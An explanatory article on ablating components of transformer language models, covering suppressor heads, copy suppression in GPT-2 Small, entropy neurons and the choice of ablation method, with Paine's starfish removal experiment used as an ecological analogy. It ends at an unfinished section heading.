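# Components whose removal improves a model's behaviour, and what ecological removal experiments teach about them

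## Ablation in language models and removal experiments in ecology

Ablation means switching off part of a neural network and comparing its output with the intact network's to find out what that part does. In a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, most parts either help or have no effect under this test. A few are harmful, and the model scores higher on an exam or behaves more safely when one of them is switched off. Ecologists have run similar experiments for decades, removing one species from a stretch of shore or grassland and recording what happens to the rest. They have learned how to quantify such effects and which conclusions a removal does not support. Their methods apply to networks only by analogy, and the analogy is imperfect in several ways.

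### How a transformer arrives at its output

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token in a text, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Most current models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand long) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers.

Each layer has two parts, attention heads and neurons. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head computes how much weight to give every earlier token, takes a weighted average of information from those positions, and adds the result at the current one. A neuron works at a single position. It computes one number, its activation, from the vector there and adds a fixed pattern to that vector in proportion to the activation.

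Heads and neurons add to the vector and never overwrite it, so the vector at any position is a running sum. Researchers call it the residual stream. After the last layer it has the form

x = x₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

where x₀ is the token's starting vector and each c is the output of one component. To get from this sum to a prediction, the model compares x with a stored vector u for each token in its vocabulary. The result is that token's logit, its raw score:

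logit(t) = uₜ · x = uₜ · x₀ + uₜ · c₁ + … + uₜ · cₙ

(Real models also rescale x just before this step, which slightly complicates the arithmetic.) Finally, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

In the second formula, each component has its own term in each token's logit, and a component lowers the logit when its term is negative. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with logits of 2 and 1, so the first has a probability of 73%. If one attention head contributes −1.5 to the first token's logit, removing that term raises the logit to 3.5 and the probability to 92%. The head suppresses that token, so removing it improves the model's prediction only if the token is correct. This calculation assumes that nothing else changes. In practice something usually does, because later layers take the residual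 stream as input and compute something different when a term is missing.

Learned features are parts that researchers extract from a trained model, unlike heads, neurons and layers, which its designers put there. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second, smaller network to split the model's internal vectors into a larger set of directions, each ideally standing for one thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They can then subtract one direction from the residual stream, much as they would switch off a head.

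### Ablation

To ablate a component is to run the model without that component's contribution, which Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe as simulating the model with the component disabled. The stored weights don't change. As the model runs, the program replaces the component's output with zero, an average or some other value, and the choice of value can alter the result. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), which zeroed attention heads one at a time, compares ablation to a "knockout" experiment in genetics, where biologists disable a gene to learn its function. The experimenter observes the difference between runs with and without the component. This difference is a net effect that combines the component's direct contribution to the logit with the effect of anything later components did differently in its absence.

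### Paine's starfish

The best-known removal experiment in ecology began in June 1963 at Mukkaw Bay, on the Pacific coast of Washington State. Robert Paine, a zoologist newly hired at the University of Washington, chose a typical piece of rocky shore about eight metres long and two metres high and kept it free of one predator, the starfish *Pisaster ochraceus*. He removed the starfish with a crowbar, as Lafferty and Suchanek recount in *Revisiting Paine’s 1966 Sea Star Removal Experiment* (2016). He left the starfish on an adjacent stretch as a control. Paine laid lines across both areas at irregular intervals and recorded the number and density of the larger invertebrates and seaweeds.

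*Food Web Complexity and Species Diversity* (Paine, 1966) reports that the control area did not change in appearance, while barnacles covered 60 to 80% of the cleared area by September. By the following June, small fast-growing mussels and goose-necked barnacles were crowding out the earlier barnacles. Most seaweeds had disappeared or were disappearing for lack of room, and the chitons and larger limpets, which graze on rock, had moved away. By the time of publication, less than three years after the first removal, the number of species had fallen from 15 to 8. Paine added that the process had not reached equilibrium and that mussels would eventually dominate the plot.

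*Pisaster* matters so much on this shore because it frees space, the scarce resource. The mussel *Mytilus californianus* is the best competitor for space and, left alone, will cover the rock. *Pisaster* eats many mussels and barnacles, removing 20 to 60 barnacles at once, and so keeps opening bare patches where weaker competitors can settle. It also eats other animals, including chitons, so its food supply does not depend on the species it holds down.

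Removing the starfish also harmed species it does not eat. A sponge and the sea slug that browses on it were displaced from the plot, and anemones thinned out, although *Pisaster* eats none of the three. The starfish had been helping them indirectly by eating their competitors for space. After the removal, another predator, a small carnivorous snail, became 10 to 20 times as dense as before. Paine thought it probably slowed the mussels, but it had no apparent effect on diversity, since a snail drills one barnacle at a time and leaves the empty shell on the rock. The measured drop from 15 to 8 species therefore already includes the snails' response, which did not make up for the loss of the starfish.

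Paine introduced the word "keystone" for such a species in a later paper (1969). Its use then spread to so many kinds of organism that a group of ecologists, including Paine, set out to define it precisely. *Challenges in the Quest for Keystones* (Power, Tilman and colleagues, 1996) defines a keystone species as one whose effect on its community is large, and disproportionately large for its abundance. Trees have an enormous effect on a forest, but they make up most of its living mass, so they are dominant species and not keystones. A cold virus that made wildebeest sneeze might have a large effect for its tiny mass, but it would not be a keystone because its total effect would be trivial. A distemper virus that killed lions could meet both conditions.

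### When a removal counts as an improvement

Paine's removal experiment left fewer species on the shore, at least by his count. Removing a component from a language model can improve or worsen the model's behaviour, depending on whether the component raises or lowers an output and whether the user wants that output.

| | The output is good | The output is bad |
|---|---|---|
| **The component promotes it** | Removal makes behaviour worse. Example: a head that raises the logit of the correct answer | Removal improves behaviour. Example: a head that raises the logit of a common misconception |
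| **The component suppresses it** | Removal improves behaviour. Example: a head that lowers the logit of the correct answer | Removal makes behaviour worse. Example: a neuron that lowers the logit of an insult |

A suppressor is a component that lowers an answer's logit, and it is worth keeping if that answer is wrong. An interfering component is one whose removal raises the score on a stated task. It either raises the logit of a wrong answer or lowers the logit of the right one, and only the second kind is a suppressor. The test score doesn't distinguish the two kinds. Because probabilities add up to one, both make the right answer less likely, and removing either raises the score. Distinguishing them requires measuring each answer's logit separately.

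The term "interfering" comes from *Causal Head Gating* (2025), in which Nam, Conklin and colleagues sort attention heads into facilitating, interfering and irrelevant. They multiply each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and adjust all the gates together to make the correct text as probable as possible, without changing the model's weights. They do this twice from the same starting point, once with a slight pressure to open the gates and once with a slight pressure to close them. A head is facilitating if its gate stays open under the pressure to close, interfering if its gate stays shut under the pressure to open, and irrelevant to the task if its gate follows the pressure. As a check, they switched heads on and off in order of their scores, and removing the interfering heads raised the probability of the correct text.

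Nam and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten random seeds for each of four Llama 3 models, on tasks in syntax, common sense and mathematics. Depending on the model and task, 14 to 59% of heads were labelled as interfering in at least one repetition, but never more than 1.3% in all ten. Most of the labels therefore depend on which other heads are present, and a different set of heads that does the task equally well can reverse them. Ecologists see a similar dependence on context in *Pisaster*, which is a powerful keystone on coasts exposed to heavy waves and a much weaker one in sheltered places.

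Whether a removal improves a system also depends on what is measured, as the starfish experiment shows. The fall from 15 species to 8 covers only species that hold space on the rock itself. Lafferty and Suchanek point out that a thick mussel bed is a habitat, with animals attached to the shells, living in the silt underneath and moving through the gaps. At Tatoosh Island, also in Washington, the rock and everything growing on it hold about 45 species where starfish are present, and more than 300 where starfish are gone and mussels have taken over. Paine said in 1966 that there were no data on the small animals among the mussels, but only 1% of the papers citing the experiment specify that it concerned species holding space on the rock.

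Ablations in language models can be just as hard to interpret. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, switched off small sets of highly active neurons and measured accuracy on four benchmarks and perplexity, which expresses how badly a model predicts ordinary text (lower is better). In the model Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell to zero on all four benchmarks, while perplexity on a standard collection of web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5. A researcher who had looked only at perplexity would have reported mild damage. Perplexity was even more misleading in the control runs, which switched off an equal number of neurons picked at random. In the small model Gemma-3-1B-IT, this cut perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles from 299 to 115, a large improvement, although nobody had any reason to think those neurons harmful and benchmark accuracy barely moved. The model was predicting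 those articles very poorly to begin with, which probably left plenty of room for an arbitrary change to help.

### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

The correspondences are as follows.

| Ecology | Language model | How the two differ |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Component | Researchers decide whether to treat a head, a neuron or a feature as the unit |
| Abundance | Size of the component's output | Output size changes from one token to the next |
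| Community | Network | A finished network gains and loses no members |
| Control plot | The intact model, run on the same text | The control is identical, not merely similar |
| Trait of the community, such as its number of species | A logit or a test score | A score has a direction that its designers chose |

Most of the differences make networks easier to study. Paine had one cleared plot and one neighbouring plot, and had to assume that the two would otherwise have developed alike. A language model can be copied exactly, so the intact and ablated versions differ only in the ablated component. That component can be restored immediately, whereas if starfish were returned to a shore, seaweed would still need time to settle and chitons to return. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats this freedom to intervene on a network at any point and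 any time as part of what makes the study of networks a strange science.

A network's weights describe the direct effect of each unit on every other, in every context, as the introduction to Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* explains. Ecologists have no equivalent and must infer which species affect which from diets, observation and experiment. The weights are hard to use, though, because one neuron takes part in several features and its role shifts with the context. Even with a complete list of direct effects, researchers still have to work out the net effect of a removal.

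Both ecologists and language model researchers face more possible removals than they can test. Power and colleagues call experimental removal the most convincing way to determine how strongly a species interacts with others, but observe that an exhaustive study would need a separate treatment for every combination of species. The number of combinations doubles with each species added. A model with a thousand attention heads has more combinations of heads than any computer could ever run, so researchers still have to choose which removals to try, even though they can copy a model perfectly and restore it instantly.

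The comparison is weakest for population growth. Mussels reproduce, spread and smother their neighbours over months and years, and the snails at Mukkaw Bay multiplied. An ablated model with fixed weights has no equivalent of a growing population. Its later components produce different outputs because their inputs have changed, and this happens within the time it takes to compute a token. Ecologists' findings about how long a community takes to settle therefore need care when applied to models.

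Searches of a preprint archive and the web up to December 2026 found no published work that applies ecologists' removal methods to language models, though they did not cover discussion forums separately. Interpretability researchers have borrowed more readily from other parts of biology. They have compared ablation with gene knockouts, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) sets out a programme for analysing artificial networks with the framework and tools of neuroscience.

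Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) drew on ecology in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, a study of small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Such a network can represent numbers as points on circles of many different frequencies. Many candidate circles are present at the start of training, but only a few remain at the end. Ding and colleagues treated the circles as species competing for limited resources and tried to describe their growth with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for predators and prey. These equations fitted the data closely but had too many free parameters to give stable predictions, and a simpler linear equation worked better. The study concerns competition during training, in a toy network that handles no language, but it includes a kind of removal test. When all but one circle were deleted, the network could not do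 the sums, but with three left it made almost no errors.

Ji and colleagues draw a closer parallel with ecology by calling the neurons they switched off "keystone neurons". To find them, they gave a model four prompts on different subjects and listed the neurons that were among the most active in their part of the network on all four. They then zeroed a growing fraction of that list until the model failed. They count any single row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, which is broader than the usual meaning. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, switching off 90 of these neurons, or 0.0072% of the total, was enough to reduce the model's score to zero on every benchmark. Switching off 90 random neurons lowered its score on a general-knowledge test from 71.3% to 70.6%.

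Whether these neurons are keystones in the ecologists' sense depends on what counts as abundance in a model. If it is their share of all neurons, they are very rare and their effect is disproportionately large. But Ji and colleagues selected them for being strongly active, so if abundance is the size of a component's output, they are among the most abundant parts of the model, closer to the trees in a forest than to the starfish on the shore. Settling the question would require dividing the damage by the size of the output removed. These neurons are also the opposite of interfering components, since the model fails completely on the benchmarks without them.

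## Copy suppression: a suppressing component understood in detail

One of the most thoroughly explained suppressors is an attention head in GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads that OpenAI released in 2019. Researchers noticed it because it lowered the model's score for the right answer on a simple language task.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification. They measured success by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" in this example. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 such sentences, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the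 higher logit 99.3% of the time.

To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues swapped one head's output for its output on a similar sentence with three unrelated names. They let the change reach the logits without passing through any other head. For three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, counting from zero), the swap sharply lowered the logit difference. These "name movers" attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. For heads 10.7 and 11.10, the swap raised the logit difference. They also attend to "Mary", but write the opposite of what a name mover writes. When Wang and colleagues flipped the sign of what these two heads would write about a name, that name ranked among the five highest logits in 98% of cases, against 12% for an average head.

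Wang and colleagues built a reduced version of the model in which only the 26 heads they had identified for the task worked normally. Its logit difference was about 3.10. Removing head 11.10 alone gave 3.13 and removing 10.7 alone gave 3.27, but removing both gave 4.07, because each head partly compensates for the loss of the other. Removing both raised the odds in favour of the right name from about 22:1 to about 59:1. Both heads are therefore suppressors, and on this task they are also interfering components, although accuracy had almost no room to improve. Wang and colleagues guessed that the heads help the model hedge, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

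### How head 10.7 works

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text instead of one type of sentence. They found that its main job has nothing to do with indirect objects. Their example is "All's fair in love and war". Once the model has read as far as "and", three things happen:

1. Earlier layers predict "love", a word that is already in the sentence.
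2. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. In another of their examples, a sentence describes Adobe users who picked easy-to-guess passwords. After "easy-to-guess", the head lowers the prediction of "Adobe", which would be a mistaken repeat, and this leaves more probability for "passwords". On the naming task, the name movers copy "Mary" and head 10.7 lowers it in the same way, even though "Mary" is correct, because the three steps don't depend on whether the copied word is right.

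The head's weights support this account. One set of weights determines what the head writes when it attends to a given token. Multiplying those weights by the model's token vectors gives a large table:

M = U · W · E

Column i of E is the vector for token i after the first layer's neurons have processed it, W holds the head's writing weights, and the rows of U are the stored vectors u that turn the residual stream into logits. The entry in row j and column i is the amount the head adds to token j's logit when it attends only to token i. If the head suppresses copies, the entries where i and j are the same token should be strongly negative. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the token itself was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the", and an earlier appearance of such a word is little reason to predict it again.

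A second set of weights determines where the head attends. McDougall and colleagues gave the head the vector for a predicted token and calculated which token in the vocabulary would attract the most attention. In 95.72% of cases, it was the predicted token itself. GPT-2 uses the same vectors to read tokens and to predict them, so a head that only matched repeated tokens might have passed this test too. But the match was much weaker when the researchers used the vector for the token being read, so the head responds to what the model is about to predict.

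These calculations assume a simplified input in which each position holds information about only one token. On real text, in 78.24% of cases where the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten it suppressed most. Often the token it suppressed most was a close variant of the one it attended to, such as "prison" when the earlier word was "prisons".

### What the 76.9% figure measures

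McDougall and colleagues then tested how much of the head's effect copy suppression accounts for by removing everything else the head does. From each earlier token, they kept only the part of the head's output that lowers that token's own logit. They also kept contributions only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the rest with averages.

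They compared this reduced head with a full ablation, in which an average replaced everything the head contributes directly to the logits. For each version they measured the KL divergence from the intact model, a number for how far one set of probabilities is from another, with zero meaning identical. The share explained is

1 − D(reduced head) / D(full ablation)

where each D is an average over many passages of web text. The result was 76.9%, so the reduced head caused only 23.1% as much disturbance as a full ablation. The figure is neither the share of occasions on which the head suppresses a copy nor the share of its benefit to the model.

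Other measures give different figures. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the token that actually comes next, so lower is better. The reduced head recovers 82% of the effect when measured by the average change in loss, but only 45% when every change counts as positive, so that improvements on some tokens cannot cancel harm on others. The 76.9% score is also less distinctive than it sounds, because the same procedure scores above 50% for many other heads in the last three layers, although none scores as high as head 10.7.

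The preprint of *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) also reports a stricter test of the attention step, in which the head's attention depended only on how strongly the model was predicting each earlier token. This recovered 25% of the effect. Allowing for related words and fitting a correction for each token raised that to 61%. Researchers therefore understand what the head writes better than what determines where it attends.

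### Why removal helps on one task and hurts on ordinary text

Removing head 10.7 makes the model worse on ordinary text. McDougall and colleagues found that replacing its direct contribution to the logits with an average raised the loss by 0.0102, from about 3.03. Its effects through later components accounted for another 0.0016. A rise of 0.0102 means that the geometric mean probability of the correct next token falls by about 1%. The head's overall benefit is small, but half of it comes from the 5% of predictions on which the head matters most. In a sample of those predictions, 80% met a three-part definition of copy suppression.

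The head also harms almost as many predictions as it helps. This is common in GPT-2 Small. Most heads in the last three layers have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of predictions, and two late heads are harmful on the majority despite helping on average. It is therefore easy to find sentences on which a head does harm, and they are weak evidence about whether the model would be better without it.

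Lowering the probability of a usually correct word can reduce a model's average loss. Suppose the model gives a copied word a probability of 95% and a suppressor reduces it to 85%. If the word is right, the loss rises by 0.11. If it is wrong, the total probability of all other words triples, from 5% to 15%, and if the true word's probability also triples, the loss falls by 1.10. The suppressor therefore reduces the average loss if the copied word is wrong more than about 9% of the time. If the model's 95% predictions were right 95% of the time, suppression would raise the average loss, but it could help an overconfident model. On the naming task, the model nearly always picks the right name, so the suppressor has few mistakes to correct.

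McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 does make the model less confident. It stood out among the heads for increasing entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability across tokens. It also reduced overconfidence, which they measured by comparing the model's stated probabilities with how often it was right. They also write that removing the head turns an overconfident model into an underconfident one. This is probably a slip, since their chart implies the opposite.

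Head 10.7 suppresses a word that might otherwise get most of the probability, much as Paine's starfish makes room for weaker competitors by eating the dominant mussel. Ecologists even measure species diversity with the formula for entropy, which they call the Shannon index. The analogy is limited because training rewards a model for the probability it gives to one correct token, so a more even spread is better only where the leading token is wrong too often. The head's suppression also applies to the current prediction, while a starfish permanently removes the mussel it eats.

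Studying the wider text also showed that two behaviours that had seemed separate had the same cause. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* had described heads that, when a sequence repeats, make the token that came next the first time less likely. McDougall and colleagues compared heads across several families of models and found that the heads that did this strongly also tended to make the correct name less likely on the naming task. Either test alone could have made such a head look specialised for that test.

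### Why suppressors develop

McDougall and colleagues offer three possible reasons why training produces such heads. The heads may reduce overconfidence in general, or they may correct earlier layers that copy too readily. They may also offset a tendency to repeat the current token, which arises when a model uses the same vectors to read and predict tokens. The third reason cannot fully explain these heads, because weaker copy suppressors also appear in the Pythia models, which use separate vectors.

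Recent work on training fits the second explanation best. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tracked performance on the naming task during the training of Pythia models, whose developers released saved copies from many stages. After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, the model with 160 million parameters (adjustable weights) preferred the right name only 31.7% of the time, worse than guessing. Its loss on ordinary text fell steadily throughout this period.

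The cause was a group of heads that copied the repeated name, "John" in the example. Dahiya and Blondin chose the heads using one set of sentences and tested them on another by replacing their outputs with averages. This raised the logit difference by 0.80 in the 160-million-parameter model, 0.29 in the 410-million-parameter model and 0.38 in the 1-billion-parameter model, so the copying heads were interfering components at this stage of training.

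The head that later suppresses "John" was almost inactive at the low point. In the smallest model, it gave the second "John" less than 1% of its attention then. This rose to 85% a thousand steps later and 93% by the end of training. When Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's final weights into the early model, accuracy rose from 31.7% to 68.7%. Copying the weights in the same way in the two larger models brought accuracy to 89.3% and 81.0%.

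In the fully trained Pythia models, this suppressor lowers the wrong name. Replacing its output with an average reduced the logit difference by 2.66, 1.76 and 1.59 in the three models, in order of model size. In GPT-2 Small, on the same task, the suppressors lower the right name, and removing them increases the difference. So we can't predict whether removing a head will help just from knowing that it suppresses a name in the sentence.

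Copying came before suppression in these models, as expected if suppressors correct earlier copying, but Dahiya and Blondin note that the order might also come from the training data. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a case that fits the correction theory less well. In its small models, which sort lists of numbers, the suppressing head works in parallel with the copying head, so it does not receive that head's output and cannot respond to errors in it. It still adjusts the result slightly and lowers the loss a little.

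### Larger models

Copy suppression is harder to attribute to a single head in larger models. McDougall and colleagues found suppressing heads in Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but each had a much smaller effect than in GPT-2 Small, which suggests that larger models spread copy suppression over more heads. On the naming task, the heads of these models did not divide clearly into some that made the right name more likely and others that made it less likely.

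Suppression can still be useful in a larger model. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) examined heads in Gemma 3-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google, that affect how its answer changes when a prompt is negated. One head, 31.13, makes the original answer ("Red" in one example) less probable. Across 1,540 pairs of prompts, the original answer became about 14% more probable when the part of the head's output that came from the answer tokens was restored to its value for the prompt without negation. The head helped to rule out the old answer but did not select the new one. In the example, its output favoured words related to black, while the model's new answer was "Blue".

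### Heads that copy false examples

Some interfering components do harm by making a wrong answer more likely, so they are not suppressors. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models a series of examples with consistently wrong labels, such as a vegetable labelled as a sport, then asked them to label a new item. They found heads in the later layers that attend to the wrong labels on similar items and copy them.

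Halawi and colleagues used only a toy task to pick five such heads in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. On average, each head raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the true label's. Setting the five heads to zero closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with true labels and prompts with false labels across 14 datasets. It caused only a small loss when the labels were true. Removing five random heads barely helped.

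The same kind of copying can be useful when a user wants a model to follow an unusual rule. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) relates these heads to others that help a model continue off-by-one addition, in which each answer in the prompt is one too high. If the two abilities share heads, deleting those heads to make a model resist false examples could also make it worse at following examples the user wants it to follow.

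Removing a copier also doesn't necessarily produce the right answer. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, tested 17 models on invented word endings. A prompt might define "-or" as big and "-nak" as many, then ask for the form meaning many big wugs, a combination it had not shown. The right answer is "wug-or-nak", but a model can instead copy an ending from the closest example and answer "wug-or-um". Six models strongly preferred the copied form. Switching off the heads that favoured it made several models favour the right form more than before, but they still preferred the copied one. In a separate experiment, the team trained a 360-million-parameter model with a penalty that almost stopped ten such heads from attending to the copied ending. The model still never produced the right form unaided. Removing a copier can reveal an answer the model already computes,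 as in GPT-J, but this smaller model had apparently not learned to compute one.

### Neurons that lower confidence

Some neurons reduce a model's confidence without targeting any particular word. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied these entropy neurons in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They depend on the rescaling that takes place just before the model computes its logits, called layer normalisation. Leaving out some details, the calculation is

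logit(t) = uₜ · x / s

where s grows with the size of the residual stream x. An entropy neuron adds a vector that has almost no effect on uₜ · x for any token but makes s larger. All the logits shrink together, so their order stays the same while the probabilities move closer to one another. If logits of 2 and 1 are halved, for instance, the first token's probability falls from 73% to 62%.

In GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues found that one of the strongest of these neurons slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents large losses when it is confidently wrong. Its effect was greatest on repeated text, where copying makes the model very confident. Holding the neuron at its average activation from the first occurrence of the text reduced entropy on the second occurrence by up to 70%.

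Later studies tested entropy neurons in other settings. *INTRYGUE* (2026) found that ablating 30 entropy neurons consistently lowered entropy in three models answering questions about a passage, while ablating 50 random neurons had almost no effect. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) studied prompts that contradict what a model learned in training. Ablating entropy neurons made models, including Llama-3-8B, somewhat more likely to copy their answer from the prompt. These neurons can therefore affect which answer a model gives as well as how confident it is.

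Entropy neurons do not explain every change in confidence. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) examined versions of GPT-2 without layer normalisation, which are overconfident. Ablating the three strongest entropy neurons in a comparison model that still had layer normalisation brought its entropy to the same level as theirs, but the losses still differed by about 2%. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training changes how confident models are, but the entropy neurons were largely the same ones before and after, with very similar weights, so the cause must lie elsewhere in the network.

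## Removing a component and checking that the improvement is real

Most late heads in GPT-2 Small harm some predictions and help others, so a higher score after a removal could easily come from the choice of test questions. A sound test has five steps:

1. State the behaviour and how to measure it before looking at any component. "Good at arithmetic" might become the share of 1,000 addition problems that the model answers correctly.
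2. Choose the components to test, either every one of a kind or a shortlist.
3. Remove each in turn and record the change in the measure.
4. Remove comparison components in the same way, to find out how much change any removal causes.
5. Settle on a component and repeat the measurement on fresh data.

Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, searched three models of about 3 billion parameters each for heads whose removal improves performance. They zeroed each of a model's 576 or 672 heads on one set of questions and kept the ten whose removal helped most. They then tried all 165 pairs and trios among those ten and chose the best-scoring set of one, two or three heads. Finally, they removed that set and tested the model on questions the search had not used. Accuracy rose for all 12 combinations of model and task. The smallest gain was 1.3 percentage points,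 for SmolLM3 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation. The largest was 13.1 points, for the same model on arithmetic, where accuracy rose from 70.4% to 83.5%.

The evidence is stronger for some of these gains than for others. Removing a component turns some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong. If it did so at random, the net change would have a standard deviation equal to the square root of the number of answers that changed. On arithmetic, SmolLM3 gained 131 correct answers out of 1,000, and even if all 1,000 had changed, the standard deviation would be only 32. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, its gain of 1.6 points is eight problems out of 500. If the removal changed the outcome on 60 problems, a net gain of eight would be about one standard deviation, which could easily occur by chance. Nguyen and colleagues also caution that they have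 not established how much the choice of heads depends on the sample of questions used in the search.

Removing a component can bring a real gain even when training has worked properly. Nguyen and colleagues proved this for a toy model with three heads and two equally weighted tasks. Both tasks supply the same input U, which task A should ignore and task B should multiply by k. The model has to use one weight w for both, so U adds an error of w² on task A and (w − k)² on task B. The total error is smallest at w = k/2, where each task has an error of k²/4. Training from small random weights puts nearly all of this weight in one head, and with probability 4/9 that head does nothing else useful. Removing it sets w to about zero, which eliminates task A's error but raises task B's to k², an increase three times as large as A's reduction. Nguyen and colleagues offer this as one way such heads could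 arise, but don't claim that it explains the gains in real models.

### What goes in the component's place

Later layers always receive some input, so removing a component means substituting something for its output.

| Method | What replaces the output | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros | Later parts may rely on the component's usual output |
| Mean ablation | The component's average output over a reference set of texts | The result depends on the reference set |
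| Resample ablation | Its output on another text | The model may act on information about that other text |
| Optimal ablation | The one constant that disturbs the model least | Someone has to fit the constant |
| Gradual scaling | A mixture of the original output and one of the replacements above | The result depends on which replacement is mixed in |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) separates a head's output into an average and a variation around it. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation keeps the average and removes the variation. The choice between them can reverse the sign of a result. Suppose a head adds 1 to the right answer's logit on one prompt but adds 3 on average across the reference texts. Zeroing the head lowers the logit by 1, so the head appears to help. Mean ablation raises the logit by 2, so the same head looks like a suppressor. Both results are correct, because the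 head's contribution on this prompt is above zero but below its average.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) puts the methods on a common scale, using matched pairs of inputs, one true and one false. Let a be the component's activation on the input the model is reading and m the midpoint between its activations on the two inputs. Replacing the activation with v gives a dose of

λ = (m − v) / (m − a)

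A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 makes it neutral between true and false, and −1 gives it the value it has on the other input. If the activation is 1 on the true input and 3 on the false one, the midpoint m is 2, and zeroing the activation gives a dose of 2 on the true input and −2 on the false one. A researcher who meant to switch the component off would have doubled its signal in the first case and doubled and reversed it in the second. Zero is neutral only if the midpoint is zero, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* reports that it rarely is for components specialised for a task.

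Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results on the naming task, so they used averages instead. They averaged over sentences with three different names, because an average over the naming sentences would have kept the fact that one name appears twice, which the task depends on. They took a separate average for each sentence template, because the word at a given position might be a verb in one template and a conjunction in another.

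Li and Janson measured how much the choice of replacement matters. They distinguish deletion, the loss of the component's information about the text, from spoofing, where the replacement gives later layers misleading information. Optimal ablation minimizes spoofing by using the constant that changes the model's predictions least. On the naming task in GPT-2 Small, its effect for the median component was 33.0% as large as that of mean ablation, 17.7% as large as that of resample ablation and 11.1% as large as that of zero ablation. All four methods remove all the component's information about the particular text, so Li and Janson attribute the larger effects of the other three to spoofing. By that reckoning, spoofing accounts for almost nine-tenths of a typical component's measured effect under zero ablation.

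Li and Janson measured distance from the intact model's own predictions, so any change counted as damage. A search for interfering components has to measure distance from the right answers instead, which makes optimal ablation riskier. The constant that replaces a component's output would be fitted to produce right answers, and it might help by itself, for example by favouring common words. The improvement would then be wrongly attributed to the component's removal.

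There is no standard method for removing a component. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices about what to replace, where and with what. A common safeguard is to repeat an experiment with a second method, because an improvement that appears only when a component's output is replaced with zeros may be an effect of the zeros. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reran its main zero-ablation experiments with averages instead of zeros, and *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated one analysis with three kinds of replacement.

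Gradual scaling gives further evidence. The experimenter replaces the output c with

αc + (1 − α)r

where r is zero, an average or another replacement, and lowers α in steps from 1 to 0. (The gates that Nam and colleagues fitted are factors of this kind, with r equal to zero, adjusted for all heads together.) If the score starts to rise with the first small reductions, the component was probably doing harm at its normal strength. If it rises only near α = 0, the model may be reacting to an input it never met in training. If it rises and then falls, the component is useful but too strong.

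Another gradual test is to remove more and more components. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) zeroed increasing numbers of heads on tasks such as completing a piece of quoted text in a program. Removing a few heads raised accuracy, but removing too many made it collapse. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the collapse came at about 200 heads on the quoted-text task and about 400 on predicting the end of a line. After the collapse, every prediction was wrong, including those that had been correct.

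The replacement also has to go in the right place. GPT-2 computes the outputs of a layer's heads side by side, then mixes them with a single matrix. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice after the mixing, which removes a little of every head's output instead of all of one head's. Across GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, the effects measured this way had almost no correlation with those from the correct method (0.057), and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Huang's code includes tests for this error, which check that an ablation changes only the intended head's slice before the mixing and that the original output returns exactly when the ablation is switched off.

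### Cage controls and random components

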